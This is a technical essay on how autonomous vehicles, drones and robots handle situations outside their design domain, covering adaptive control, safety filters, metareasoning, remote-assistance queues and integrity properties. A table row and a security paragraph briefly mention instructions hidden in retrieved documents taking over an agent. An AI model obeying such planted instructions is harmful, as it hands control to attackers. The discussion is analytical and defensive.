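Changing the model during operation can correct such mistakes if the system receives informative feedback and survives long enough to learn from it. *RoboAda* (2026) tested this on robots with weakened joints, heavy payloads and other physical changes that their control policies could not observe. Success rose from 33.0% without adaptation to 69.6% with it. When nothing had changed, *RoboAda*'s method matched the original policy's 95.0% success rate, but all except one of the rival adaptive methods did worse. That drawback is serious if most alarms are false, because the system would then mostly be adapting when nothing had changed.

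A system that adapts to strange conditions might also perform badly when ordinary ones return. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) tested this by adding increasing weight to a robot's calf or torso and then removing it. The robot immediately regained its normal performance with both adaptive methods tested.

The X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, shows how badly adaptation can go wrong. As the air pressure changed, its flight control system adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move for a given input. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the plane's last flight, in 1967. A minute after launch, an experiment in a wingtip pod began to disturb the plane's electrical system, and the disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. The plane later went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted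 dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second. The plane started to break up 17 seconds later, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The control system was known to oscillate at or near maximum gain, and Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the system. Interest in adaptive control continued after the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes an alternative controller that is based on stability theory and accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the control system for its Space Launch System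 rocket uses concepts from the X-15.

### Eight requirements, and whether they are fair

Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements for responding to situations outside a system's design scope:

1. Survival: the system should generally avoid outcomes that would destroy it, since it may not get a second attempt.
2. Irreversible effects: it must make progress even though it often cannot undo what has happened.
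3. Several goals: it must handle long, complex tasks whose objectives may conflict.
4. Partial observation: it must manage with sensors that show only part of the situation.
5. Open world: it must learn new strategies and change existing ones.
6. Any timescale: it should react quickly when it has to and think for longer when it can.
7. No rehearsal: it must respond to a situation it has never practised, and persist with its mission while doing so.
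8. Quick improvement: it must do better after only a few such encounters.

They then argue that every existing family of methods fails at least one of these. The table gives their main objections.

| Family of methods | What the system does | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Applies general knowledge from training | Open world |
| Extended deliberation | Replans or learns a new model | Any timescale; possibly survival and persistence |
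| Default fallback | Follows a preset policy, such as a drone's return to base | Quick improvement; persistence, if it abandons the task |
| Return to familiarity | Heads for states it knows | Irreversible effects; persistence; quick improvement |
| Slow learning | Carries on as usual and adjusts gradually | Survival |
| Choice by type of novelty | Identifies what is new, then picks a method | Any timescale |
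| Deliberation with a time limit | Replans, then falls back if time runs out | Any timescale; quick improvement |

This criticism is largely convincing for methods used alone. A preset policy cannot improve itself, but a working system contains many mechanisms, and one can make up for what another lacks. For example, the fallback itself does not have to provide quick improvement, because that improvement is for the next encounter. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet more information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Such updates are not always enough, though. The Austin incident happened a month after Waymo had told the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

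Some of the requirements also conflict. A drone that returns to base is more likely to survive, but it gives up its mission. Wray and colleagues say in their introduction that a system should resume its earlier tasks "when feasible and apt". By that standard, returning to base is a failure only if the drone could reasonably have continued.

They also object to combinations of methods. Choosing a response by the type of novelty ignores urgency, although the same novelty might call for careful replanning on one occasion and immediate escape on another. A preset time limit also ignores how much time the situation allows. Both criticisms are correct, but developers can change how the system selects a response without replacing the responses themselves. If a car calculates its time limit from its speed and distance, the last combination in the table can meet the timescale requirement whenever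 those measurements are reliable. The eight requirements are a fair test of a whole system, with some allowance for the conflicts, but not of any one mechanism, and the paper's own proposal is itself a combination.

That proposal draws on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that people quickly judge a situation on general dimensions, such as how new and urgent it is, whether it helps their goals and how much control they have over it. These judgements shape their emotions. For example, an unexpected event outside someone's control may bring relief if it suits their goals and fear if it does not. Wray and colleagues suggest that an artificial system could make similar judgements and use them to choose between a quick rule of thumb and longer deliberation, which is a form of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason.

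The paper reports no implementation and says only that the approach could potentially meet all eight requirements. The approach would struggle under the standard the paper applies to other methods, because a car that cannot distinguish lava from rock would have no reason to judge the lava urgent. The paper also criticises fallbacks for depending on design assumptions, but somebody would have to design or train this approach's link between appraisals and strategies, which the paper lists as an open problem. It says human behaviour generally meets the requirements, but five other vehicles also passed the school bus in Austin.

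There is some evidence for metareasoning on its own. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of directing software agents on long tasks, using the same models and budget. Agents with a separate level for deciding how to proceed did better in every matched setting, and their advantage grew with the budget. However, the paper argues that this level needs its own memory and several steps to investigate, and a car with 0.9 seconds to spare would not have time for those steps. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) instead proposes a design with no structural boundary between ordinary reasoning and metareasoning, so an agent can switch quickly between them. This is also a framework whose details remain open. Wray and colleagues do not yet say which arrangement they favour.

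### Staying safe, ending safely and keeping plans open

Zheng and colleagues describe some of these responses mathematically. They study contingencies, which they call "known unknowns" because designers know what form the event could take but not whether or when it will happen. The system is always in a *mode*, such as "tyre intact" or "tyre burst", and each mode has its own set of safe states. A controller can either continue the task while keeping the system inside a safe set, or end the task and bring the system to a safe end state.

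To stay safe, it is not enough that the present state is safe. The system must remain in a smaller set, X_inv, from which it can always continue safely. If f(x, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x, the condition is

for every x in X_inv, there is a u such that f(x, u) is also in X_inv

A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs v²/14 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, ignoring the time its brakes take to build up. At 20 metres per second, that is 28.6 metres. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car can stop in time, so it is inside X_inv as far as braking is concerned. At 25 metres, its state is still safe because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. If it cannot steer around the obstacle either, it has left X_inv. A safety filter lets the normal controller act while the next state will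 remain in X_inv, and otherwise changes the command as little as needed to keep the state there.

To end safely, rather than only stay safe, the system must reach a suitable end state within a finite number of steps, remain safe on the way, and be able to stay there. An aircraft, for example, can only try to stay safe until it can land. In driving, the end state is called the minimal risk condition. An emergency stop that causes a collision does not satisfy the definition, even if the car is stationary afterwards. Zheng and colleagues add that proofs of a safe stop often assume that other road users obey the rules. If they don't, the stop may cause a crash.

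They also distinguish methods by when the system commits to a plan. A *reactive* method acts once the mode is known or reliably inferred, for example by switching to a backup after a sensor has failed. A *proactive* method keeps several plans open while the mode is uncertain. It builds a tree of possible futures and makes a driving plan for each, but all the plans must begin with the same actions until the system can observe which future it is in.

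Suppose a parked van may be hiding a pedestrian who would become visible only when an approaching car is 20 metres away. A purely reactive car arrives at 20 metres per second and cannot stop in time. A proactive car plans for a possible pedestrian and slows beforehand to 16.7 metres per second (about 37 mph), the highest speed from which it can stop within 20 metres. If nobody appears, it speeds up again.

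But the tree quickly becomes too large to compute, and a planner that prunes it may discard the possibility that matters. The planner also looks only a limited distance ahead. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend combining proactive and reactive methods by requiring every branch to end in a state from which a reactive controller can keep the car safe. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for internal faults, such as a dead sensor, and increasingly use proactive ones for uncertainty about what other road users will do.

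The review also finds that researchers can often prove that a controller will keep a vehicle safe from physical hazards, assuming that they know the vehicle's equations of motion and that disturbances and measurement errors stay within stated limits. For unfamiliar objects and misunderstood scenes, however, they rely on empirical tests and probabilistic methods. The review classes all four works it lists for such cases as probabilistic. Nobody can state in advance how wrong a perception system will be about something new, so researchers lack the error limits that the proofs require. A proof that the Tempe car could stop for a correctly identified pedestrian would not have applied when the car misclassified her as a vehicle.

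An unforeseen input has no mode or branch in the tree, because nobody thought to include it. Precautions against foreseen events may still help. A car that has slowed in case a pedestrian is hidden behind the van will also have more time to react if a runaway shopping trolley comes out instead.

### Adapting a verified controller outside its design domain

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method intended to extend formal guarantees beyond the operational design domain (ODD). SAVE first divides the domain into a grid of situations. In the paper's example, an autonomous ship observes the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) and whether the minimum time to a collision is short or long, which gives 18 situations.

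Test data supply the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, or from a situation to a failure on a known list. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of failure from each starting situation and compares it with a safety requirement. The difference is the situation's criticality score. If the requirement is a 96% chance of success and the calculated chance is 85%, the score is 0.11.

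SAVE updates the probabilities as the ship gathers data, and repeats the check. If the current situation violates a requirement, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score and blocks it by removing every transition out of it, so that the ship can go no further in the model. It then recalculates, and repeats the process until the model meets every requirement or SAVE has blocked the maximum number of situations, which was four in the experiments.

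Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants of a simplified maritime case, randomly changing the transition probabilities to represent conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), such as faster vessels. A fixed controller violated at least one requirement in every variant, while SAVE found a controller without violations in 14 of them.

Those 14 successes provide only a modest guarantee. Each controller had to keep the probability of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations below 0.95, and the probability of having too little time to react below 0.99. If the collision risk were the same in each situation, the first limit would allow a risk of nearly 6% every time. The method could use much stricter limits, but these experiments do not show how often it would then find a controller.

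The guarantee applies to the model, and it holds for the ship only if the ship detects and classifies other vessels correctly, its updated probabilities are accurate, the list includes every relevant failure, and conditions outside the ODD still fit somewhere in the grid. Faster vessels do fit, so they are an example of the mildest kind of unforeseen input, in which the concepts are familiar but the values are not. A drifting container that the ship cannot classify may not fit.

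Blocking a situation also has to correspond to something the ship can do. Vázquez and colleagues treat it as a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but leave the full implementation of such manoeuvres to future work. In their model, a ship that enters a blocked situation stays there and never reaches a failure, but a real ship takes time to stop, and another vessel may still be heading towards it.

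## Choosing when time, computation and human attention are short

The ship keeps moving while a program such as SAVE recalculates. The longer a system takes to reach a better decision, the less time it has to carry it out, so any system that can compute before acting also has to decide when to stop computing and act.

### When more thinking is worth the delay

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard answer in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action with benefits and costs of its own. The benefit is that the system may choose something better to do, and the cost is whatever the delay does to the outcome. In simplified form:

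value of computation = (expected value of the action chosen after thinking) − (expected value of the best action now) − (cost of the delay)

The system should keep computing while this value is above zero, and then act. A computation that cannot change the system's choice has no value under this rule, even if the system would learn a lot from it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its software cannot classify an object 60 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The other 26.7 metres give it 1.33 seconds to think at full speed. (The Tempe car would have had only 0.9 seconds at this distance, because its braking built up slowly.)

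Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the object is solid, that hitting it would do 1,000 units of harm, and that an emergency stop would do 20, mostly through the risk of a collision from behind. Driving on has an expected harm of 100, so the best immediate action is to brake. If another second of processing were certain to identify the object, the car would brake only when it had to, and the expected harm would fall to 2. The extra processing would then save 18 units, or 18q if it succeeds only with probability q.

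Delay does almost no harm for the first 1.33 seconds, but the harm rises steeply after that. If the car starts to brake a tenth of a second past that point, it hits the object at 4.9 metres per second (11 mph). If it starts half a second past it, it hits at 11 metres per second (25 mph).

Developers can estimate q for a familiar kind of object by counting how often a second look corrected the label in recorded drives, but they have no such record for an object unlike any seen before. In Tempe, q turned out to be zero, since the software never settled on the right label despite more than four seconds of extra readings, but nothing in the software could have revealed that at the time. The 10% and the 1,000 are just as doubtful when nobody knows what the object is.

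Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald avoided an endless regress by judging each step of thinking as if the system would act immediately after it. This is quick, but it can undervalue steps that help only in combination, and working out something unfamiliar may well take several such steps.

Driving researchers mostly use signals that are easier to compute than the benefit of further reasoning. According to *SAGE-Drive* (2026), existing methods decide how much to reason from the complexity of the scene, the model's uncertainty, the available computing power or feedback from the planner. *SAGE-Drive* instead estimates in advance how much reasoning will help and uses the estimate to allocate a fixed reasoning budget, which is closer to Russell and Wefald's rule. But such an estimator presumably learns from scenes in which extra reasoning did or did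 not help, so it is likely to be least reliable on an unforeseen input.

Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the question from single computations to whole programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in a given class of environments. If V(l, M, E) is the average performance of program l on machine M in environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

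l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run. They constructed such programs for a simple model of a mail sorter working to deadlines. The definition never asks for more computation than the machine can do, and it lets developers settle much of the question of how long to think before deployment.

The weakness of bounded optimality here is that someone has to specify the class of environments, E, and an unforeseen input may lie outside it. For example, a program can be bounded optimal for every street its developers described and still behave badly on a street they left out.

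Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that a system will always lack knowledge and resources, and conclude that its designers can expect only a "best effort". Their architecture lets a system change the priorities of its goals and redirect processor time to the most urgent ones when resources run short. However, they limit it to missions that do not require rigorous determinism, which makes it poorly suited to a drug pump or a car's brakes.

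Delay can greatly reduce how often current language models succeed. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks on web pages and in games that keep changing, such as winning an auction before it closes. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the clock was paused while they reasoned, but only 14% and 24%, respectively, when it kept running. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects under time pressure. Speed alone was not enough either, as Jev 1.13 answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of tasks, compared with 36% for the much slower GPT-6 Astra.

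### Slowing down while thinking

The car in the example does not have to think at full speed. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, then after t seconds it has covered 20t − t² metres and slowed to 20 − 2t metres per second. It can still stop in time as long as

20t − t² + (20 − 2t)²/12 ≤ 60

which holds until t = 2.25 seconds. By then the car has travelled 40 metres and slowed to 15.5 metres per second, from which it needs the remaining 20 metres to stop. Gentle braking has therefore given it almost 70% more time to think.

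The same calculation for other rates of braking gives the figures below. The last column assumes that the car keeps computing until the deadline, finds that the object is harmless, and accelerates back to its original speed at the same rate it braked.

| Braking while thinking (m/s²) | Time to think (s) | Speed at the deadline (m/s) | Time lost if the object is harmless (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 20.0 | 0 |
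| 1 | 1.67 | 18.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 3.33 | No deadline | 0 | 6.0 |

Braking at 3.33 metres per second squared stops the car just short of the object and is much gentler than an emergency stop, although drivers behind may dislike it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared seems a reasonable compromise, because a false alarm then delays the car by half a second. That delay is acceptable many times a day, even if most of the system's alarms are false.

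Gentle braking reduces the risk of delay. The car can calculate that risk from its speed and distance without knowing what the object is, but it cannot estimate the benefit of thinking longer. Braking gently also leaves the car free to stop, change lane or carry on. When a system faces something it does not understand, an action that gives it more time and keeps several responses available is often better than the action that looks best based on a guess about the object.

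This reasoning depends on the physics of the machine. An aircraft that slows too much will stall, and a car that slows to avoid one danger may be hit by a lorry close behind. The better action is the one that leaves more safe responses available a few seconds later, and for some machines that means keeping going.

### Keeping fallbacks within reach of a slow answer

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built this idea into a system called AESOP, described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). It lets a fast-moving robot query a language model that takes seconds to respond.

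AESOP first runs a quick check. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares the embedding with stored ones from uneventful operation and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. In most of the experiments, the similarity threshold let 95% of the uneventful observations pass. Detection and embedding together take about 0.05 seconds on a computer that a drone can carry.

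An alarm triggers a query to a larger language model, which judges whether the anomaly matters and, if so, chooses a fallback. A delivery drone, for example, might land in a field or a car park. While the query runs, the planner keeps a route to each fallback. All these routes share the same first K seconds, where K is the longest the reply should take. The drone usually slows down as it flies this shared stretch, and every fallback is still within reach when the reply arrives.

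The researchers tested this in 500 simulated flights with K set to 1.5 seconds. A simple planner, which looked for a route only after the reply, reached the chosen landing place in 15% of flights. A planner that always kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay reached it in 23%, and AESOP reached it in 100%. The second planner had fallbacks ready when the alarm came but lost them while it waited for the reply.

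The 100% figure follows from the design, since the simulation assumed that every reply would arrive in time. It also measures only whether the drone reached the place the language model chose, not whether the choice was sensible. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, correctly judged whether to intervene 90% of the time but dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies.

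The assumed delay was optimistic too. Sinha and colleagues measured mean reply times of 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. For real drone flights they used GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds, a limit that 95% of 500 trial queries met. No reply came late during the flights, but the trial queries suggest that about one in twenty eventually would, and the safety proof does not cover late replies. They leave open whether the system could pick a fallback by itself when time runs out, so developers would be wise to specify one in advance.

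A car can use this approach only if it detects the object from far away. With K at 4.3 seconds and a speed of 20 metres per second, it must detect the object 119 metres away if it keeps its speed while waiting, or 78 metres away if it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared. At 60 metres, the answer would come too late in either case. Driving systems that send difficult scenes to a slower reasoning path allow that path only about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

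### Doing the slow thinking beforehand

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to run the slow queries before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, FORTRESS, which also addresses a weakness of AESOP. AESOP's fallback sites were fixed in advance, and its planner could not distinguish an empty roof from a burning one.

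During normal flight, FORTRESS uses a vision-language model to find places that fit a general strategy, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. The query takes 5.8 seconds on average. FORTRESS also uses a language model to list general dangers, such as high temperature or being near a human, which takes 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model. It then sets a threshold for each danger from descriptions of safe scenes. A new description counts as unsafe if its embedding is closer to one of the dangers than safe scenes normally are.

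When an alarm comes, the system only has to check a description against the stored dangers, which takes 0.011 seconds, and plan a route that avoids the unsafe areas, which takes 1.28 seconds on average. In one test, a walking robot on a building site treated a person and a ladder as safe when they appeared separately, but classed a person standing on a ladder as a danger. Its safe examples contained no such case.

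FORTRESS found and carried out a safe roof landing in more than 90% of simulated trials. The failures occurred when every roof had something unsafe on it. A planner based on AESOP flew into places such as a rooftop party because it planned routes around obstacles without considering what they meant. Another planner used for comparison kept its distance from every object and often found no route.

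Preparation of this kind can become outdated. A roof that was empty when the drone stored it may have people on it a minute later, so in simulation FORTRESS kept checking for objects and replanning as the drone approached. The list of dangers matters more. Ganai and colleagues argue that the details of dangerous scenes vary without limit but that most fall under a few general types. This is plausible, and it would mean developers have to foresee the types of harm but not each input. On the building site, the best version missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions. A drone can also hover while the planner runs, but the car in the braking example has only 1.33 seconds, and the planner would use 1.28 of them.

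Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, found a use for answers that arrive late. Their pavement robot has a fast planner that proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, while a vision-language model picks the best path from an image that may be seconds old. The robot does not follow that pick directly. It adds a bonus to each current path that resembles it:

score = planner's score + λ × e^(−age/τ) × similarity to the model's choice

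Here λ sets the model's influence and τ, usually 3 to 5 seconds, sets how quickly its advice fades. In simulation, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time when the advice was 5 seconds late. When it simply followed the late advice, its success rate fell sharply once the delay exceeded 2 seconds. The simulation always gave the adviser the best path, so it tested tolerance of delay but not the quality of real advice.

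Their tests on recorded scenes give a rare direct measure of the benefit of extra computation. In difficult scenes, the planner's own choice deviated from a human operator's path by 1.64 metres on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite cut this to 1.21 metres and took 1.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash cut it to 1.16 metres but took 8.1 seconds, which is 6.4 seconds longer for a further 5 centimetres. With τ at 4 seconds, advice from the faster model would keep 65% of its weight and advice from the slower one 13%. In routine scenes, the vision-language model did worse than the planner alone.

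The robot can only stop or follow a path that its planner has generated. This limits the damage from bad advice, but it doesn't help when an unfamiliar situation requires a path that the planner would never generate.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a robot that acts at once on familiar input, reasons once if the input is partly unfamiliar, and halts if the input is wholly unfamiliar or the situation remains unclear after reasoning. Limiting the robot to one round of reasoning is a crude but effective answer to the regress. However, the robot chooses among these responses at the first time step, when a pause does little harm. Izzo and colleagues also trained the partly unfamiliar category on blends of data from successful and failed runs, which a truly new input may not resemble.

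None of these designs helps if the alarm comes too late. *RESCUE* (2026) compared when monitors of robot policies raised an alarm with the last moment the robot could still have recovered. Every real monitor was late in more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible, partly because the chance to recover often disappeared early. *SafeLoop* (2026) takes a more promising approach by forecasting hazards and, if necessary, returning the robot to an earlier position known to be safe.

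### How long a person takes

A system can also ask a human, who may immediately recognise something the software cannot. People who are already paying attention can respond very quickly. In the games in *Realtime-Bench*, human players acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, where players first had to understand unfamiliar rules, they succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the best model. Tang and colleagues suggest that people need longer when the rules are new to them, as they often are when an autonomous system asks for help.

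Someone who has not been paying attention is slower to respond. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people driving a simulated automated car to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers may still not steer well at first. The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues cites roughly 35 seconds for them to stabilise their steering after taking over, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 700 metres.

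Average takeover times are misleading here because the system cannot predict whether its driver will need two seconds or 25. A handover is reasonable when the car can detect a problem, such as the end of its mapped area, half a minute ahead. When an object is 60 metres away, handing over without also braking amounts to doing nothing.

### When every car asks at once

A remote operator can serve many vehicles because few need help at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, and each needs one minute of help every ten hours. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 600 minutes, which would occupy about 1.7 operators. If a single event makes every vehicle need one minute of help every ten minutes instead, the work would occupy 100 operators.

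The company would need some spare staff even on an ordinary day, because requests come in clusters. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary around an average of one minute, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 2.3 minutes with two operators, under 15 seconds with three, and about half a second with five. Five operators therefore seem more than enough for an ordinary day, and a manager might want to cut one.

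If the event happens with five operators on duty, 100 requests arrive each minute at first and the operators answer five. Vehicles waiting for an answer make no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it lengthens, but after five minutes it contains more than a third of the fleet. If nothing changes, it levels off with about 950 vehicles stopped, each waiting a little over three hours for one minute of help. Doubling the staff to ten would still leave about 900 stopped.

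Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 followed this pattern, though nobody outside the company can check the numbers. Waymo paused its service during the outage, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

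More details emerged at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so the people trying to clear the cars were competing with those cars for human attention.

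Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car and has not published the number of requests. A rough calculation suggests that the total number of requests was not the problem. If each of the 7,000 successful crossings that day had needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over eight hours, about 15 operators could have handled them. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or come largely from cars that failed to cross.

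Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That description fits the software that recognised dark traffic lights, but software also decides when a car should ask for help, and a rule that worked for each car separately failed when all the cars applied it together. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Disclosing the ratio of operators to cars would be a modest start, because a city cannot work out the effects of a large outage without it.

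Russell and Wefald's rule applies to human attention as well as to computation. A request is worth making if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the harm from waiting for it, which depends on the length of the queue. A car that calculates that a dark junction is probably clear should request help if the wait is five seconds and go ahead cautiously if it is ten minutes. Each request also lengthens the wait for every other car, and no single car takes that delay into account, so the company has to build it into the rule. The company could also have an operator answer once for a whole district instead of once for each car. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, which should help the most urgent cases but does not shorten the queue.

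A car that asks for help also needs a safe place to wait. Koopman said that self-driving vehicles generally stop when they are unsure and then ask for help. A car that does this in a traffic lane gives up its best fallback before the length of the wait is known. If K is the time a human needs to reply, AESOP's method suggests that the car should first move to where it can safely stand for that long, and ask on the way. If K could be an hour, the car needs a parking space. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a machine's local protection must keep working when remote services do not, so the car has to be able to find the parking space by itself.

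## Whether fixed integrity properties determine the next action

When neither more computation nor a remote operator can supply an answer in time, a system has to act on what its developers settled beforehand. That includes its integrity properties, the conditions that every state or action must satisfy. The system can quickly check each possible action against these properties without estimating the value of further computation, and engineers can verify the check before deployment. For most unforeseen inputs, however, the check does not determine the next action, because either several actions pass or none does.

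### Three meanings of integrity

Engineers use the word "integrity" in several ways, and a system can have integrity in one sense while lacking it in another.

In functional safety, integrity means reliability. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for functions such as an emergency shutdown, according to how rarely they may fail. A level 3 function that operates only on demand must fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure in 100 million hours and considers AI components alone currently unable to guarantee it. But a level describes only how dependably a function works when activated. Even if the Tempe car's brakes had met the highest level, the car would still have hit the pedestrian because its software did not apply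 them in time.

In computer security, integrity means protecting data and authority from improper change. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks programs and data by how trustworthy they are. A program may not read data ranked below it or write to data ranked above it. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses need a different kind of protection, in which staff can change records only through approved procedures that keep them consistent, and nobody controls a whole transaction alone. Rules like these can stop text on a web page from rewriting a software agent's instructions, but they do not determine which authorised action the agent should take.

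The remaining meaning is the one at issue here, a fixed condition on behaviour such as "stay able to stop before the obstacle".

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "integrity" even more broadly. They divide the integrity of an AI system, together with the people and institutions around it, into five layers.

| Layer | What has to hold | Example of a failure |
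|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The system represents evidence and uncertainty faithfully enough for people to judge how far to rely on it | A cited document lends authority to a conclusion it does not support |
| Control | Instructions, permissions and limits on action withstand attacks and pressure to optimise | Instructions hidden in a retrieved document take over an agent |
| Temporal | The system stays safe over long interactions, stored memories and updates | An agent stores a false statement and later treats it as established |
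| Organisational | Institutions can still audit the system, override it, assign responsibility and learn from incidents | Reviewers approve outputs without the time or authority to check them |
| Ecosystem | The wider information environment stays diverse and open to inspection | New models train mostly on the output of older ones |

These layers describe a whole deployment, and most of them are matters of degree. They can also conflict. For instance, letting a model retrieve documents may make its answers more accurate while giving attackers a way to insert instructions. Kasneci and Kasneci offer the framework for diagnosing hidden risks, and it seems useful for that, but it would be little help to a car with half a second to choose an acceleration.

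### Avoiding harm and making progress

Computer scientists divide requirements on behaviour into *safety properties*, under which something bad never happens, and *liveness properties*, under which something good eventually does. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a general definition of liveness in 1985. They treat a behaviour as an endless sequence of states. A violation of a safety property, such as a collision, happens at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can always still be satisfied, whatever has happened so far, so a car that has stood at the kerb for a week has not yet violated "the car eventually reaches its destination". Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on such sequences is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

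Integrity properties are safety properties, so a system can satisfy them without making progress. A parked car can satisfy every "never" rule its developers wrote, since it hits nobody and breaks no speed limit, but it does not get its passengers to their destination. Sifakis makes the same point about what he calls invariant goals, which an agent must maintain continuously to prevent undesirable outcomes. To make progress, the agent must also pursue transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre or charging a battery to 80%. It needs both kinds because transient goals do not prevent undesirable outcomes. When several actions are safe, the agent usually chooses between them based on its transient goal.

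Developers can turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a deadline. "Arrive within 30 minutes" can fail at a definite moment, so developers could add it to the list of integrity properties. But then a closed road may leave the car with no action that satisfies every property on the list.

Without a deadline, progress is hard to enforce. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) shows this for shields, components that block or replace actions that would break a requirement. Ideally a shield is minimal, so it never interferes where another correct shield would not. A system with two actions, *a* and *b*, might be required to choose *a* at least once. The shield has to step in eventually, because otherwise a system that always chose *b* would never comply. But if it steps in at the 100th choice, it interferes needlessly with a system that would have chosen *a* at the 101st.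 The same problem arises however long the shield waits, so no minimal shield exists for this requirement, and somebody has to decide how long the wait should be.

### What the claim requires

Let A(x) be the set of admissible actions in state x, meaning those that break none of the properties and leave the system able to keep them afterwards. The properties fix the next action only if three things are true:

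1. The system can evaluate the properties on the input it has received.
2. A(x) contains at least one action.
3. A(x) contains no more than one action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle d metres ahead. Every half second, it chooses an acceleration a between −6 and +2 metres per second squared. Its only rule is to stay able to stop before the obstacle. In half a second it covers 10 + 0.125a metres and its speed becomes 20 + 0.5a, from which full braking needs another (20 + 0.5a)²/12 metres. An acceleration is therefore admissible if

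10 + 0.125a + (20 + 0.5a)²/12 ≤ d

| Distance to the obstacle (m) | Admissible accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 60 | −6 to +2 (everything the car can do) |
| 45 | −6 to +0.92 |
| 40 | −6 to −1.90 |
| 33.3 | −6 only |
| 30 | None |

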